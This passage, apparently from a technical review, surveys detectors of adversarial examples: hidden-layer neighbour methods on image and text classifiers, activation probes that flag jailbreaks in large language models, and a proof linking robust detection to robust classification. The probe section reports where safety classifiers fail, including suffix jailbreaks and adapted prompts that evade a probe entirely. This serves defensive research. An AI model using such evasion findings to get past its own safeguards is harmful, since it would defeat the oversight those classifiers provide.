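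None of these clearly improved on multiplying the single-layer p-values. The comparison used average precision, which summarizes the share of alarms that are real as the detector lowers its threshold to catch more attacks. For PGD attacks on SVHN, average precision was 0.739 for the plain product, 0.738 with pairs added, 0.725 for the harmonic mean without pairs and 0.716 for the joint method. The joint method probably needed more data, since it had only 500 to 5,000 clean images per class. The independence assumption behind the plain product is false, but it did little harm on these networks.

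### What the additional layers contribute

Raghuram and colleagues also measured what happens when JTLA uses only the last few layers. The table gives average precision for PGD at a budget of 1/255 and for Carlini-Wagner at $\kappa = 0$:

| Layers used | SVHN, PGD | SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits only | 0.635 | 0.914 | 0.740 | 0.966 |
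| Last two | 0.644 | 0.921 | 0.741 | 0.969 |
| Last three | 0.685 | 0.939 | 0.747 | 0.966 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.963 | 0.771 | 0.966 |

This is fairly good evidence for Papernot and McDaniel's idea that lower layers help reveal an attack. Using all layers helped in three of the four cases and made no real difference in the fourth, a Carlini-Wagner attack, which works directly on the logits. But the gains on CIFAR-10 were small, so a defender with a similar network might reasonably save computation by not searching the wide early layers.

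Most of JTLA's improvement over DkNN on standard attacks seems to come from comparing each layer with its own normal range and considering the other possible classes, and less from the finer label counts. The two-group statistic uses the same counts as DkNN, yet in an earlier version of the work, which called the method ReBeL, it did about as well as the full statistic on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, except against an attack designed for neighbour-based detectors.

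### Comparison with five detectors

Raghuram and colleagues compared JTLA with DkNN, the Mahalanobis score, LID and two detectors that mostly use the network's final layers. "The odds are odd" (Odds) adds noise to the input and checks whether the gaps between logits shift unusually. The trust score compares the input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the other classes. The Mahalanobis and LID detectors trained on attack examples, while the rest used only clean data.

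JTLA had the highest average precision in almost all the standard tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The Mahalanobis score, Odds and DkNN each did well in some tests and badly in others, and LID did badly in nearly all of them. On MNIST, Odds and the trust score were sometimes as good as JTLA or better. The Mahalanobis score was best at detecting out-of-distribution images, but it had been trained on examples of such images from other classes.

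The earlier version also reports results at a fixed false-alarm rate, which are more useful to a defender. There the system keeps the network's label unless the detector rejects the image, and then substitutes the detector's own best guess. With thresholds set for a 2% false-alarm rate, the share of Carlini-Wagner images that ended up with the correct label was:

| Dataset | $\kappa$ | ReBeL (early JTLA) | DkNN |
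|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 52.7% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 28.4% | 8.6% |
| SVHN | 0 | 63.3% | 1.3% |
| SVHN | 14 | 56.2% | 1.6% |
| MNIST | 0 | 88.9% | 4.5% |
| MNIST | 14 | 86.7% | 4.9% |

The network alone would have labelled almost none of these images correctly, so nearly every correct label required a rejection. ReBeL must therefore have detected at least about half of the $\kappa = 0$ attacks on CIFAR-10. It may have detected more, since the label it substitutes after a rejection could be wrong.

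DkNN's 4.5% on MNIST is far below the 94.4% that Papernot and McDaniel reported for the same attack. They used DkNN's label for every image, whereas here DkNN could correct only the images it rejected. The gap probably arose because DkNN accepted most of the attacked images at this threshold, although the two studies also used different networks. If so, DkNN is much better at recovering labels than at detecting attacks when false alarms must be rare.

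### An attack designed for neighbour-based detectors

To test JTLA against a better-informed attacker, Raghuram and colleagues designed an attack on the neighbour counts. Like Sitawarin and Wagner, they replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

$$N_c(x) = \sum_\lambda \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(f_\lambda(x), f_\lambda(x_i))^2}{\sigma_\lambda^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity. The width $\sigma_\lambda$ determines how quickly a stored image's contribution fades with distance. For an image of class $y$, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and minimises

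$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + w \ln N_y(x + \delta) - w \ln N_t(x + \delta)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The other two push the image away from stored images of its true class and towards those of the wrong class, at all layers at once. The attacker searches for the smallest weight $w$ that works, taking up to 1,000 gradient steps for each weight tried. The attacker knows the network and the general design of the defence but may not know the threshold or which layers the defence uses.

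The results differed by dataset:

- On CIFAR-10, the Fisher version of JTLA did best even though the attack targeted it, as Raghuram and colleagues point out in their slides. The Mahalanobis score and the joint version of JTLA were close behind.
- On SVHN, Odds had higher average precision than JTLA. JTLA did better for small perturbations when they counted only false-alarm rates below 20%.
- On MNIST, the Fisher version got much worse as the perturbations grew, while the joint version did best.

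An upward slope in the published average-precision curves doesn't show that attacks with larger perturbations are easier to detect. Each point covers all attacks up to a certain perturbation size, so points for larger perturbations include more attacks, and the share of adversarial images rises from 0.5% to as much as 30% along a curve. Average precision usually rises when attacks are more common, even if the detector is no better at separating them from clean images. Comparing different detectors at the same point is still fair.

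The attack also leaves out much of what JTLA checks, because it is designed to win the neighbour vote, while JTLA tests whether the mix of neighbour labels is typical for the predicted class. Suppose that images predicted as "5" usually have 60% of their first-layer neighbours labelled "5". An attack that raises this to all 75 neighbours wins the vote, but the statistic becomes $75 \ln(1/0.6) \approx 38$, compared with 0 for an image with the usual shares. The detector could therefore reject the image because an unusually large share of its neighbours are labelled "5".

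The definition of success also favoured the attacker in one respect, because an attack succeeded if the defence's final label was wrong, even if the detector had rejected the image. A more demanding test would put the smooth counts into JTLA's own score and require the attacker to keep that score below the threshold. JTLA resisted an attack on neighbour votes fairly well on two of the three datasets, but it might not resist an attack on its own score.

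### Training classes to mix

JTLA changes how the detector combines layers and leaves the network alone. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, change the representations instead. This is the extra training term that Papernot and Frosst used to control how much the classes mix. It takes the representations $h_i$ and labels $y_i$ of a batch of $b$ training examples at one layer:

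$$\ell = -\frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \ln \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|h_i - h_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{-\|h_i - h_j\|^2/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the chance of picking an example of the same class when closer examples are more likely to be picked. The constant $\tau$ sets how much distance matters. If $\tau = 1$ and an image has one neighbour of its own class at squared distance 1 and one of another class at squared distance 2, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If both neighbours are at squared distance 1, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69, so a high loss means that the classes are mixed.

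Frosst and colleagues found that maximising this loss in the hidden layers, while minimising the usual classification loss, improved accuracy on new data and uncertainty estimates for outliers. They suggest that the network then has to find features that several classes share. An unfamiliar input still gets a predicted class, but it has fewer neighbours from that class in the hidden layers than a normal input does, and DkNN can detect this by counting neighbours.

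The result is about outliers, which don't adapt to the detector, so it gives little reason to expect robustness against an informed attacker. Mixed classes might even help such an attacker, because images of the wrong class would already be closer. The method also requires retraining the network, while JTLA works with an existing one.

### Influence functions

Cohen and colleagues' own detector adds a second way of linking an input to the training data. An influence function estimates how the loss on an input $x$ would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more during training:

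$$I(z, x) = -\nabla_\theta J(x, \hat{y})^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta J(z, y_z)$$

The gradients are with respect to the network's weights $\theta$, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large negative value means $z$ helped the network reach its prediction.

The detector finds the most helpful training examples for an input, then measures how they rank among the input's nearest neighbours in the network's representations and how far away they are. For a clean image, the helpful examples tend to be close neighbours. For an adversarial image, helpfulness and closeness are much more weakly linked, so the helpful examples may rank far down the list. A logistic regression learns to distinguish clean from adversarial images using these ranks and distances.

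This check is sensible because it doesn't depend on the nearest examples being the ones that influenced the prediction. Cohen and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection across six attacks and three datasets, although DkNN did better against EAD on CIFAR-100. The detector requires a lot of computation because it has to estimate the influence of many training examples for every input. Unlike JTLA, it also has to be trained on known attacks.

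All six attacks targeted only the classifier. Someone attacking the detector as well would need a lot of computation to get exact gradients of the influence scores, but they may not need those gradients, because attackers got past LID without using its gradient. They could instead try to move the image close to training examples that already support the wrong label, which should improve both the ranks and the distances.

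### Graphs of neighbours and graphs of layers

DkNN treats the neighbours as a list of labels and ignores how they relate to each other. *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead builds a graph whose nodes are the input and nearby reference examples, some clean and some adversarial. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each connection, then classifies the input as clean or adversarial. The method learns which nodes to connect while training this network.

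They tested it against six attacks on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another ten-class photograph dataset) and ImageNet. They report better detection than earlier methods in both white-box and gray-box settings, which usually means that the attacker has full or partial knowledge of the defence, respectively. The reference set includes adversarial examples, so the defender has to choose in advance which attacks to represent. However, they also report success against attacks that weren't used to build the detector.

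*GraphRectify*, by Arash Vashagh and Roozbeh Razavi-Far, also uses a graph, but its nodes are four stages of the network's processing of a single input, and it doesn't search the training data for neighbours. The detector averages each stage's feature maps, converts the result to 128 numbers, and links the stages according to their cosine similarity. The stages then exchange information along these links in two rounds. If there were only two stages, with a similarity of 0.5, each would give 80% of the weight to its own information and 20% to the other's. After the second round, a small network estimates the probability that the input is adversarial.

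Vashagh and Razavi-Far aim to keep a detector when the defender replaces the network it protects. The new network's representations mean something different, so using the old detector unchanged gave an average AUROC of 0.299, worse than guessing. They keep the part of the detector that processes the graph and train only new conversion layers and a small correction for each stage. The correction compares the new network's stage with the matching stage of the old one and can change each of the 128 numbers by at most 0.1.

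They trained the detectors on PGD attacks and tested three changes of network on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN. Average AUROC depended on how much of the training data they used for the new network:

| Share of data | Transferred detector | New detector from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.764 | 0.789 |
| 5% | 0.878 | 0.850 |
| 10% | 0.903 | 0.856 |
| 25% | 0.918 | 0.854 |
| 100% | 0.918 | 0.850 |

Transfer was worse with 1% of the data, when reusing an old detector might be most useful. The detectors trained from scratch hardly improved with more than 5% of the data, possibly because training was so short. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, it lasted five rounds of at most 2,560 images each, however much data was available. The transferred detector had the same limit but started with parts that had already been through a full training run, so longer training might narrow the gap between them. Transfer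 also requires the defender to keep running the old network alongside the new one.

All these figures come from adaptive attacks. The attacker maximised the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss for the label "clean", with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to about 9%, so they clearly fooled it, but it is less certain that they tested the detector hard enough. The transferred detector's AUROC rose from 0.836 against one-step FGSM to 0.874 against 20-step PGD and 0.912 against a 100-step attack. More steps should make an attack harder to detect if the attacker uses them to avoid detection.

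The attacker gave equal weight to changing the label and fooling the detector in every test, and the classification loss can keep growing after the label has changed. The extra steps in the longer attacks may therefore have increased confidence in the wrong label instead of helping to fool the detector. When Kalita and Singh's attacker put more weight on fooling the detector, the detector's AUROC fell sharply, although at the highest weight most attacks failed to change the label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call for stronger adaptive attacks, and varying that weight would be an easy first step.

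## Hidden-layer scores in language models

Text classifiers also turn their inputs into hidden-layer vectors, so DkNN's neighbour search works on text with few changes. In *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) replaced the softmax of several text classifiers with DkNN. They wanted a better way to find which words a prediction depends on, and did not run any attacks.

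### DkNN on text classifiers

DkNN needs vectors of the same size for every input, but sentences vary in length. Wallace and colleagues therefore used two standard designs that produce fixed-size vectors. A BiLSTM reads the sentence word by word in both directions, and its final state at each layer is the representation. A convolutional network (CNN) scans groups of three to five words and keeps each filter's strongest response. They searched for neighbors in five layers of the BiLSTM and four of the CNN, with $k = 75$ and an exact search instead of hashing.

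Accuracy hardly changed on five tasks:

| Task | BiLSTM | BiLSTM with DkNN | CNN | CNN with DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 86.7% | 86.6% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 82.7% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Topics (TREC) | 91.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| Opinions (MPQA) | 88.9% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Subjectivity (SUBJ) | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 93.1% |

A sixth task, SNLI, is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A BiLSTM scored 81.2% on it with softmax and 81.0% with DkNN.

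Their conformity score is the share of neighbours, counted across all layers, that have the predicted label. If 300 of the 375 neighbours found in a BiLSTM have that label, conformity is 80%. Calibrating the score with Papernot and McDaniel's method didn't improve the explanations.

### Which words matter

A common way to measure a word's importance is to delete it and see how far the score for the predicted class $y$ falls:

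$$g(w_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without word $i$. Wallace and colleagues did this calculation with either conformity or softmax confidence as $f$, and compared both with a gradient-based method. On film reviews averaging about 20 words, conformity highlighted 3.65 words per review, softmax confidence 5.79 and gradients 5.32. The two older methods often highlighted words such as "about" and "movie".

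They also tested whether the methods took context into account. They wrote 66 positive sentences containing phrases such as "terribly impressive" and ranked the words in each sentence from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68 with softmax confidence and 1.1 with gradients, so both nearly always treated it as the most negative word. With conformity, its average rank was 7.9.

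An explanation that highlights fewer words isn't necessarily correct. Conformity can stay at 100% after a word is deleted simply because the same neighbours remain closest. Wallace and colleagues note that using conformity sometimes highlights no words when a review expresses praise in several ways.

The SNLI results are more useful because they could help a developer notice that a network relies on a shortcut. Some words in that dataset give the answer away. For example, people often used "nobody" and "sleeping" when writing contradictions. Conformity ranked 14 of 15 such words as more important than softmax confidence did, and the two methods tied on the remaining word. However, nobody knows exactly which words the network used.

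The neighbouring training sentences were less helpful than neighbouring images had been. Wallace and colleagues found none that a person could read as an explanation. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a later method that uses conformity to adjust uncertain predictions and can find mislabelled examples.

### What an activation probe reads

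A large language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes an activation vector for each token at every layer. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these vectors as input. Developers use probes to flag harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answer the model would normally refuse. Someone writing a jailbreak can change the whole prompt, whereas an attacker perturbing an image is limited in how much they can change it.

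The simplest probe is linear. For a token with activations $h$, it computes

$$s = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself doesn't change.

Developers choose which layers to read in different ways. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read one layer from the middle of Google's model. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations from all layers into one vector and found that using fewer layers made the probe worse. This result gives some support to DkNN's approach of checking every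 layer, although their probe, unlike DkNN, learns how much weight to give each layer.

A probe also has to combine the scores of many tokens. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The average is only 0.067, so averaging can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the highest value of a moving average, $m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$, where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$. In the example, the moving average reaches 0.79 after three harmful tokens, while a single stray token at 0.9 would raise it to only about 0.48.

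A probe that reads just one token is also vulnerable to ordinary typos. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo strongly changes the activations at the token where it occurs, but that the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. Having the probe read a later token closed 95% of the resulting performance gap.

### Where the labels come from

Training a probe requires examples of what it should flag. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained theirs on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They had Claude models generate the prompts from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, and added variants in other languages, ciphers and known jailbreak templates. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write and grade their examples, then removed the ambiguous ones. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label attack prompts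 and harmless questions that resemble them.

Labels are harder to use when the probe monitors an answer as the model writes it. A label covers the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. *Constitutional Classifiers++* handles this by averaging the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weighting the training loss at position $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

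where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score before $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 1. If one position scores −3 and another scores 3, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore barely affects training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs a lot.

### Setting a threshold for real traffic

Developers can set a probe's threshold from its scores on harmless prompts, as JTLA does with clean images. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets it to limit false alarms to 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted error on validation data. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

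Like DkNN's calibration, this works only if the harmless prompts resemble the ones that arrive later. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On real users' prompts, a linear probe's false-alarm rate was 12.4% to 19.8%, depending on the language model. Some of the probe's harmless training examples also came from Dolly, which probably made the calibration prompts look unusually safe.

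Resetting the loose threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% or below, but it also reduced the average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna.

Updating the language model can cause a similar problem. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran 18 tests that kept the same probe and threshold after an update. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.006. Shire and Kim restored the rate without new labels by scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold.

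### Detection rates and costs

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares two linear probes, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

| Test | Linear, average | Linear, moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
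|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.41% | 16.78% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed long attacks | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
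| Missed published jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.41% | 8.74% |

The simple average missed almost every attack in a long prompt. The moving average caught nearly all of them but raised many more false alarms, because a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens has many chances to produce a high score. The selected probe avoided both problems and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the Gemini classifier. It still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns.

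Probes take little extra compute because they use activations the language model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, running a linear probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate language model with four billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, whether or not anyone was attacking the model. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe detected 43% of these conversations, and the best language-model classifier detected 55%. They concluded that the probe was too weak to use alone if every false alarm affected a user, but that it could be a useful first filter.

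Anthropic's probe did much better on a narrower task. It was tested on roughly 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat exchanges. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, meaning that the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never flagged it. The test reused old exchanges, so the attackers hadn't been trying to fool this probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

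The production system uses the probe as a first stage. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the combined system would have refused 0.05%. This is a practical way to handle rare attacks, because most false alarms lead to extra computation instead of interrupting a user. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% for the earlier system.

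Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours testing the production system and found only one serious weakness. But a probe alone can fail completely against attackers who adapt to it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts and none of 300 adapted ones.

### Recognising attacks and measuring support

A probe's score can disagree with the credibility score from Papernot and McDaniel's DkNN because the two measure different things. A probe learns to separate harmful examples from harmless ones, so a high score means that an input resembles the kinds of harm in its training data. Credibility measures how well the training data support a prediction.

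Suppose a classifier sorts requests by topic. A plainly worded request for malware could have high credibility because hundreds of its neighbours are labelled "computing", but a good probe should still flag it. A harmless question in a rare dialect might have low credibility because few training examples resemble it, but the probe should not flag it.

Like other detectors trained on known attacks, probes can fail on unfamiliar ones. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports accuracy above 98% on data like the training set and drops of 15 to 99 percentage points on other data. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a probe trained on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, on three of four language models, it caught almost none of the jailbreaks from one family, which add a strange suffix to the request. A simple measure of text improbability caught all of these jailbreaks on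 three models, but only 12% to 25% of jailbreaks across all twelve families. A detector could use both signals, since unusualness and harmfulness are different properties.

DkNN itself would be hard to run on a large language model's training data. Storing the 46-layer model's activations at every layer takes about 377 kB per token at two bytes per number. A billion tokens would therefore take about 377 TB, and developers train large models on trillions. The training data also have no "harmful" or "harmless" labels for DkNN to count, because the model is trained to predict the next token.

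The closest relative of DkNN for language models, MTK, uses a small labelled reference set instead. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) introduced it. In the version that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, the set has 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, MTK ranks them all by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the $k$ nearest harmless ones:

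$$r_\ell = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of harmful prompts closer than the $j$-th nearest harmless one. With $k = 3$, the result is 3.33 if the harmless prompts rank first, third and sixth, and 2 if they rank first, second and third. MTK then flags prompts whose ranks change from layer to layer in a way unusual for harmless prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues compared MTK with the linear probe, using thresholds set on real users' prompts. Each cell gives the probe's result, then MTK's, averaged over the twelve families.

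| Language model | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 / 0.935 | 70.5% / 57.0% | 36.3% / 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 / 0.962 | 68.3% / 74.2% | 41.6% / 17.4% |
| Mistral | 0.881 / 0.943 | 50.6% / 60.8% | 28.6% / 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 / 0.912 | 40.3% / 55.4% | 18.8% / 36.9% |

MTK had the higher AUROC on three models, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the probe caught more jailbreaks on three models. Both methods caught fewer than half of the jailbreaks at that rate. Anthropic's much better results may be due in large part to its larger training set, which included disguised requests as well as plain ones.

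MTK's results also depend on which harmful prompts are in the reference set. On Llama-3, MTK detected 0.2% of the suffix jailbreaks. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 harmful reference prompts with suffix jailbreaks, detection of that family rose to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven jailbreak families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement reduced detection of suffix jailbreaks from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

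## Why a robust detector would imply a robust classifier

Many of the detectors described so far looked strong until someone designed a better attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that anyone with a detector that withstands every perturbation up to size $\varepsilon$ can turn it into a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to $\varepsilon/2$. This limits how much easier robust detection can be than robust classification. Researchers had often hoped that detection would succeed where robust classification had failed, because noticing that an input is suspicious seems easier than working out what it originally showed.

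Robust classifiers have improved slowly, and researchers have tested them thoroughly. If a detector's results imply a classifier far more robust than any known one, either the detector is a major breakthrough or its tests were too weak.

### Robust error when the model may reject

For an ordinary classifier $f$, the robust error at distance $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that have a misclassified version within $\varepsilon$:

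$$R^{\varepsilon}(f) = \Pr\big[\text{some } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x}) \leq \varepsilon \text{ has } f(\hat{x}) \neq y\big]$$

Here $y$ is the true label of $x$, and $d$ is the distance in the norm that defines the budget. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error.

Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier and a rejection rule combined. For each input, the detector $g$ returns either a label or $\bot$, which means "reject". Its robust error is

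$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}}(g) = \Pr\big[g(x) \neq y, \text{ or some } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x}) \leq \varepsilon \text{ has } g(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\big]$$

The detector can therefore succeed on an altered image by rejecting it. It must still accept the clean image and label it correctly, so a detector that rejects everything has a robust error of 100%.

A single bad input within $\varepsilon$ counts as a failure, even if no attacker would find it. Tests with particular attacks therefore give only a lower bound on the robust error.

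### Turning the detector into a classifier

Given a detector $g$ and a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run $g$ on $\hat{x}$. If $g$ accepts the input, return its label.
2. If $g$ rejects $\hat{x}$, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $g$ accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

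Suppose the detector is robust on a clean input $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label assigned to $\hat{x}$ must be $y$, the true label of $x$, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search can't come back empty. The clean input $x$ is itself within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and the detector accepts it. The search might find some other accepted input $x'$ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

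$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

so the detector must label $x'$ correctly too. The classifier is therefore right on every input where the detector is robust, and its robust error at $\varepsilon/2$ is no higher than the detector's at $\varepsilon$. Its accuracy on clean inputs is at least as good as the detector's, because it copies every label the detector gives.

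For a small example, suppose each input is a single number, with clean cats at 0 and clean dogs at 10. A detector labels inputs from −1 to 1 "cat" and inputs from 9 to 11 "dog", and it rejects everything else. It is robust at $\varepsilon = 8$, because a cat moved by up to 8 never reaches the region labelled "dog". The classifier searches within 4 of what it receives:

| Cat moved to | Detector's output | Range searched | Accepted inputs in range | Classifier's output |
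|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | cat | none | not needed | cat |
| 4 | reject | 0 to 8 | 0 to 1 (cat) | cat |
| 5 | reject | 1 to 9 | 1 (cat) and 9 (dog) | cat or dog |

The last row shows why the guarantee stops at half the distance. The detector can flag an input at 5 as abnormal, but that input could have started as either a cat or a dog, so its position doesn't determine the correct label.

Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

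### Why an impractical classifier is still informative

This classifier would take far too much computation to run on real images. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, it has to search within 4/255 of the input, so each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images. A gradient-based search might often find an image that the detector accepts, but the proof requires a search that always finds one if it exists.

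However, the construction needs no additional training data. It uses the trained detector unchanged and does all its extra computation when it receives an input. Tramèr argues that data, more than computing power, limits the robustness of current classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but not on new ones. For one artificial task, researchers have proved that robustness needs more data no matter how much computation is available. If data is the main limit, a very robust classifier built without more training data would be surprising even if it were very slow.

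Later results weaken this argument a little. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) increased robustness by training a larger network on 300 million synthetic images, which required more computation but no new photographs. They gained only three percentage points, though, and did so with more computation during training, whereas Tramèr's classifier uses its extra computation after training.

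Because the reduction preserves the amount of data, it also carries some known limits over to detectors. For certain tasks, for example, researchers have proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a high robust error at distance $\varepsilon$. Detectors for those tasks must then have a high robust error at $2\varepsilon$. (Tramèr's paper gives the distance for detectors as $\varepsilon/2$, but the theorem supports only $2\varepsilon$.)

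### From a classifier back to a detector

The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ if it rejects every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of an input it labels differently.

If this detector accepts an altered input $\hat{x}$ at distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$, then the classifier gives every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ the same label as $\hat{x}$, including the point halfway between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. The classifier labels that halfway point correctly because it is robust at $x$, so it also labels $\hat{x}$ correctly.

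In the cat and dog example, a classifier that divides the two classes at 5 would produce almost exactly the detector described above. But a detector built from a classifier this way rejects every clean input near a class boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020) has a provable robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a practical detector by Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) reaches 37% at 8/255. The classifier reaches 33% at 8/255, and the detector reaches 32% at 16/255.

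### A check on 14 published detectors

Tramèr used the reduction to check 14 published detectors. Few papers report robust error with rejection, so for most detectors he estimated a lower limit on the claimed robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \geq 1 - (\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{clean error})$$

The formula adds the three failure rates, which assumes that no image fails in more than one way, so the actual claim may be stronger than the result. He then compared each result with the accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. A detector passes the check if its result is no higher than that accuracy.

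At least six of the 14 detectors read hidden layers. They include LID, the Mahalanobis score and JTLA, as well as a detector by Reuben Feinman and colleagues that combines kernel density with prediction variability. David Miller and colleagues model the density of hidden activations, and Shiqing Ma and Yingqi Liu check whether activations follow patterns seen in normal inputs. Their results were:

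| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget $\varepsilon$ | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at $\varepsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | $\ell_2$, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| JTLA | MNIST | $\ell_2$, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
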